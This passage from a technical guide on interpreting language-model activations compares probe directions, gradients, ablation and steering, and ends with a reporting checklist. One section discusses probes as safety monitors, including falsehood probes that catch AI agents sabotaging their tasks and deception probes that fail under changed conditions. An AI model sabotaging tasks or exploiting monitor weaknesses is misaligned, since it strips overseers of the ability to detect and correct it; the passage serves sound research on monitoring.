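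| At baseline | None | None | Yes | The concept is decodable, and these tests found no sign that the output depends on this direction | The model uses the concept along another direction or at another position |
| Any | Effect | Effect | No | Each of several directions affects the output | The runs share a subspace and differ only within it |
| Any | None | None | No | The concept is decodable | Neither method had enough data to settle on a direction |

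### When ablation has no effect

An ablation that changes nothing is the easiest result to overread, because later layers may use a second copy of the concept that the ablation left intact. *Refit the Probe* shows how much this can matter on parity, the task of tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. In a fine-tuned language model, Mamba-130M, ablating the probe direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. That direction carried no more variance than a random one, so ablating it barely changed the activations. Ablating 256 directions, found by the repeated-probe method of amnesic probing, removed 89% of the model's above-chance accuracy, while ablating random subspaces of the same rank removed about 1%. These controls matched the rank but not the variance, and 256 directions are a third of the layer, so the 89% may include some general damage. Even so, the first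 ablation revealed little about whether the model relied on parity information in that layer.

One run of a smaller Mamba model gave much better evidence that the model did not need a layer's information. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51.4%, where chance is 50%, and the model still solved the task. Even this result covers only linearly decodable information at one layer.

### What overlap adds to an intervention

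A probe's direction can overlap with the gradient even when the model doesn't use the concept, because a gradient can be large along a coordinate that never varies on real inputs. The model can also use a concept without any overlap, as in the earlier example with correlated noise, where the concept shifted the output although the gradient was perpendicular to the probe's weights.

Galeone and colleagues add that detection has no single direction to compare with. Both of their detectors separated real places from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the cosine between the two detectors' directions was only 0.11. The cosine between detecting and controlling directions also did not predict behaviour, since it was similarly low in Gemma 2 2B, which usually made up an answer about an invented place, and in Llama 3.2 1B, which always declined to answer.

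They propose testing whether the controlling direction also works as a detector. It detected the habit of wrapping output in code-block marks almost perfectly, but its AUROC for invented places was only about 0.7. However, the code-block label describes the model's own behaviour, while the other label depends on whether a place exists, which Gemma's answers often ignore. A direction built from output weights should detect the behaviour it produces, so the choice of labels may explain much of the difference.

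Overlap is more useful for choosing what to test. In the truth experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, ablating the SAE features that ranked high for both probe alignment and gradient had about twice the effect of ablating those most aligned with the probe. Overlap can also help explain a failed intervention. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes steered truthfulness weakly in Llama and Qwen, roughly as expected from their low cosine with the mean difference.

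### Matching the verb to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using a ladder from the theory of causation, in which evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Does A vary with B? | Probes, SAE feature activations | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Interventional | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, steering, interchange | "affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
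| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "computes", "the mechanism" |

Some researchers place gradients on the associational rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. A gradient gives only the effect of very small changes, so without a further test, an overlap between a probe's direction and a gradient can't support the claim that the model uses that direction.

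Counterfactual claims are easier to test in networks than in patients in a medical trial, because researchers can rerun the same input with an edited activation. The difficulty is deciding which edit counts as changing the concept, and what should stay fixed while it changes.

Joshi and colleagues also separate several pairs of claims that bear on overlap:

- **Local sensitivity and general importance.** A gradient at one input may differ from the gradient at the next.
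- **Existence and uniqueness.** A successful DAS search finds one direction that works, and others may work equally well.
- **A subspace and its axes.** Finding a rank-4 subspace gives no reason to attach a meaning to its first basis vector.
- **Alignment and identity.** If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" describe the direction equally well.

A pilot study of 50 papers compared the wording of 185 claims with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording to claim more than the evidence supports. A language model did the main annotation under human oversight. When seven models repeated it with a fixed prompt, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, so the study supports an estimate no more precise than "roughly half".

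"Encodes" and "represents" are best avoided. The instructions for the pilot study put both words on the counterfactual rung, but the authors' checklist puts "X encodes Y" on the associational rung. Since specialists in the wording of claims use "encodes" in two senses, other readers will also understand it in different ways.

### Criteria for a concept subspace

A stronger claim is that a subspace *is* the model's representation of a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets four criteria for this claim. The paper splits each activation into the part inside the subspace and the rest, then measures what each part reveals about the model's next word. The table gives its results for grammatical number in English verbs, using a one-dimensional subspace found by LEACE. The ideal score is 1, but scores can slightly exceed it because they compare edited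 activations with the originals.

| Criterion | Requirement | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The rest has no information about the concept | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Encapsulation | The subspace has all the information about the concept | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Containment | The subspace has no other information about the next word | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Stability | The rest keeps all the other information about the next word | 1.00 | 1.05 |

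Correlations make erasure hard to measure. Suppose a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Number could then be predicted from the choice of verb, so the rest of the activation would fail the test even if the subspace were exactly right. Guerner and colleagues break this correlation by combining the subspace part of one activation with the rest of another, drawn at random. But this can create activations that the network never produces, a problem Grant and colleagues also found with interchange interventions.

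Controlling a model's output through a subspace doesn't show that the subspace contains the whole concept or only that concept. Guerner and colleagues' subspace for grammatical number had only about half the information that encapsulation requires. Yet when they replaced its contents with those from singular or plural contexts, both models chose the intended verb form almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one. The same method failed for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, where encapsulation was 0.34.

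### Why effects depend on context

The same direction can change the output on one prompt and do nothing on another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by measuring the total probability of the tokens that express a concept. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, J the Jacobian from the activation to the logits, and r a vector with 1 for each concept token and 0 for every other token. A small push v changes the concept's probability by about

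σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by p.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the push affects the logits. The second, responsiveness, measures how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.03 when P is 0.001. The same effect on the logits therefore matters about 16 times as much when P is 0.5. The third factor, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

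Shafran and Geva pushed activations along mean differences for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared contexts in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the push suppress the concept. Some of this is arithmetic, because the formula multiplies the factors and one small factor makes the product small. The more informative findings are that ordinary contexts differ enough for each factor to matter, and that the formula remains useful for pushes of finite size.

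They also computed the best direction for each concept in each context. In most models, the average cosine between directions from different contexts was below 0.2, and in early layers it was close to zero. Their formula inverts a sensitivity matrix, much as an unpenalised probe inverts a covariance matrix, so noise along insensitive directions may account for some of the variation.

These results limit what an average over a dataset can show. Effects of opposite sign cancel, as in a mean gradient. Prompts on which the model is very unlikely to express the concept also pull the average effect towards zero. A claim should therefore specify the contexts tested and the shares of prompts with positive, negative and negligible effects.

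Averaging over prompts can also make a model look sensitive to more directions than it is on any one prompt. Shafran and Geva found a median of 23 to 47 effective sensitive directions per context, depending on the model, while Sarkar and Deka estimated nearly 2,000 for Gemma-2-2B on general text. Both results can be right if the model is sensitive to different directions in different contexts.

Shafran and Geva then trained "causal probes", linear probes confined to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for a concept. Their median detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but their steering scores were 17% higher in Llama and 118% higher in Gemma. The causal probes often steered about as well as mean differences, so the gain is mainly over ordinary probes.

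### Does a monitor need a causal direction?

Many probes serve only as monitors, flagging dangerous requests or false statements, for example. Such a probe needs to be accurate where it is used, and it can be accurate whether or not the model uses the probe's direction. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used falsehood probes to monitor AI agents that sabotaged their tasks. With false alarms held at 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a language model monitor did. That result supports using the probe as a monitor, even without evidence from ablation or steering experiments.

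Critics answer that a direction unconnected to the model's mechanism may stop tracking the concept when conditions change. Probes can fail in this way. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested deception probes on sarcasm, characters with limited knowledge such as a medieval peasant, and translations of deceptive lines. The probes often raised false alarms, although none of these texts involved an intent to deceive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes complement text-based classifiers in detecting cyber misuse, but both still have trouble when conditions change. Text-based classifiers don't use the model's activations, so a non-causal direction can't be the only cause of the trouble.

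Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly on five tasks and on ten altered versions of them, with changes such as typos or another language. Some probes read activations that interventions had linked to the task's variables, while others read the last token of the prompt or background activations. Averaging their AUROC figures gives the following.

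| What the probe read | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations linked to the task's variables | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Background activations | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The first two kinds of probe started with almost the same accuracy, and the causally chosen one lost less of it, which supports the critics. The advantage came from three of the five tasks; on the other two, the scores were almost identical. The background probes lost the least, but they started with lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues got their best results from a method that inserts the located variables into other inputs and checks whether the model gives the same answer. This method did best on eight of the ten altered tasks, but it needs many extra runs per prediction.

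Probes can also become more robust without any causal test. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes from one set of maths problems to another within the same model. Ordinary probes had an AUROC of 0.63, while probes that used each activation's relation to a set of reference examples reached 0.75. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) found that training transferred almost fully between kinds of conversation for probes that detect high stakes, but much less for probes that detect whether the assistant followed an instruction. Probes for instruction-following therefore need training data that covers each kind of conversation.

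A causal link is a reason to expect a monitor to remain accurate, but the monitor still needs testing under the conditions expected in use. Passing those tests is evidence that the monitor detects the behaviour under those conditions, but not that the model has a deception mechanism at the location the monitor reads.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A layer has 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine between a probe direction and the average gradient is 0.12. The cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.0156, so 0.12 is nearly eight standard deviations from zero. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.9 for the probe and 0.7 for the gradient raises the cosine to 0.12/√0.63, or 0.15. Ablating the probe direction or a random direction lowers accuracy by 1 point, while ablating the gradient direction lowers it by 22 points.

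These results support the following claim:

> A linear probe can decode the concept at this layer. The probe's direction overlaps slightly with the average gradient, but more than uniformly random directions would. On the prompts tested, ablating the probe direction lowers accuracy no more than ablating a random direction does, while ablating the gradient direction lowers it by 22 points.

Low overlap between the probe direction and the gradient direction doesn't show that the model does not use the concept, because later layers could read the concept from the mean-difference direction or from a second copy. It also doesn't show that the gradient direction represents the concept, even if ablating that direction changes the model's answers, because the ablation may remove other information the model needs to answer.

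A cosine of 0.12 between the two directions doesn't support the claim that the model uses what the probe reads. Only 1.4% of each direction's squared length lies along the other. The overlap might be just as large with a probe trained on shuffled labels, or with the gradient of an unrelated output.

The number of test prompts also limits what one can claim. Suppose that, among 1,000 prompts, ablating the probe direction makes 30 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. This result rules out a loss near 22 points, but not a loss of 2.

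### A reporting checklist

This list adapts the seven-item checklist of Joshi and colleagues to comparisons between probes and sensitive directions.

- **Claim.** Write it in one sentence, with a verb that fits the strongest test performed.
- **Location.** Name the model, layer and token position. Confirm that the probe reads the same vector that the intervention edits, because some software returns the activation from before a block or after a final normalisation.
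- **Output and prompts.** Define the output as a number, and describe how the effect varies across prompts as well as its average.
- **Directions.** Explain how each one was fitted, including the penalty and the data used to choose it.
- **Overlap.** Give it next to a matched baseline and the agreement between reruns.
- **Interventions.** Give the effects of ablation and steering next to those of random directions. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) adds a useful control by also ablating a direction that failed its earlier checks. If that changes behaviour too, the ablation may be disturbing the model in general.
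- **Remaining information.** After an ablation, report the accuracy of a newly fitted probe.
- **Uncertainty.** Resample whole questions if each question produced several outputs, because outputs from the same question aren't independent.
- **Rival explanations.** List those that the tests leave open.
- **Scope.** Name the models, tasks and kinds of prompt to which the claim applies.
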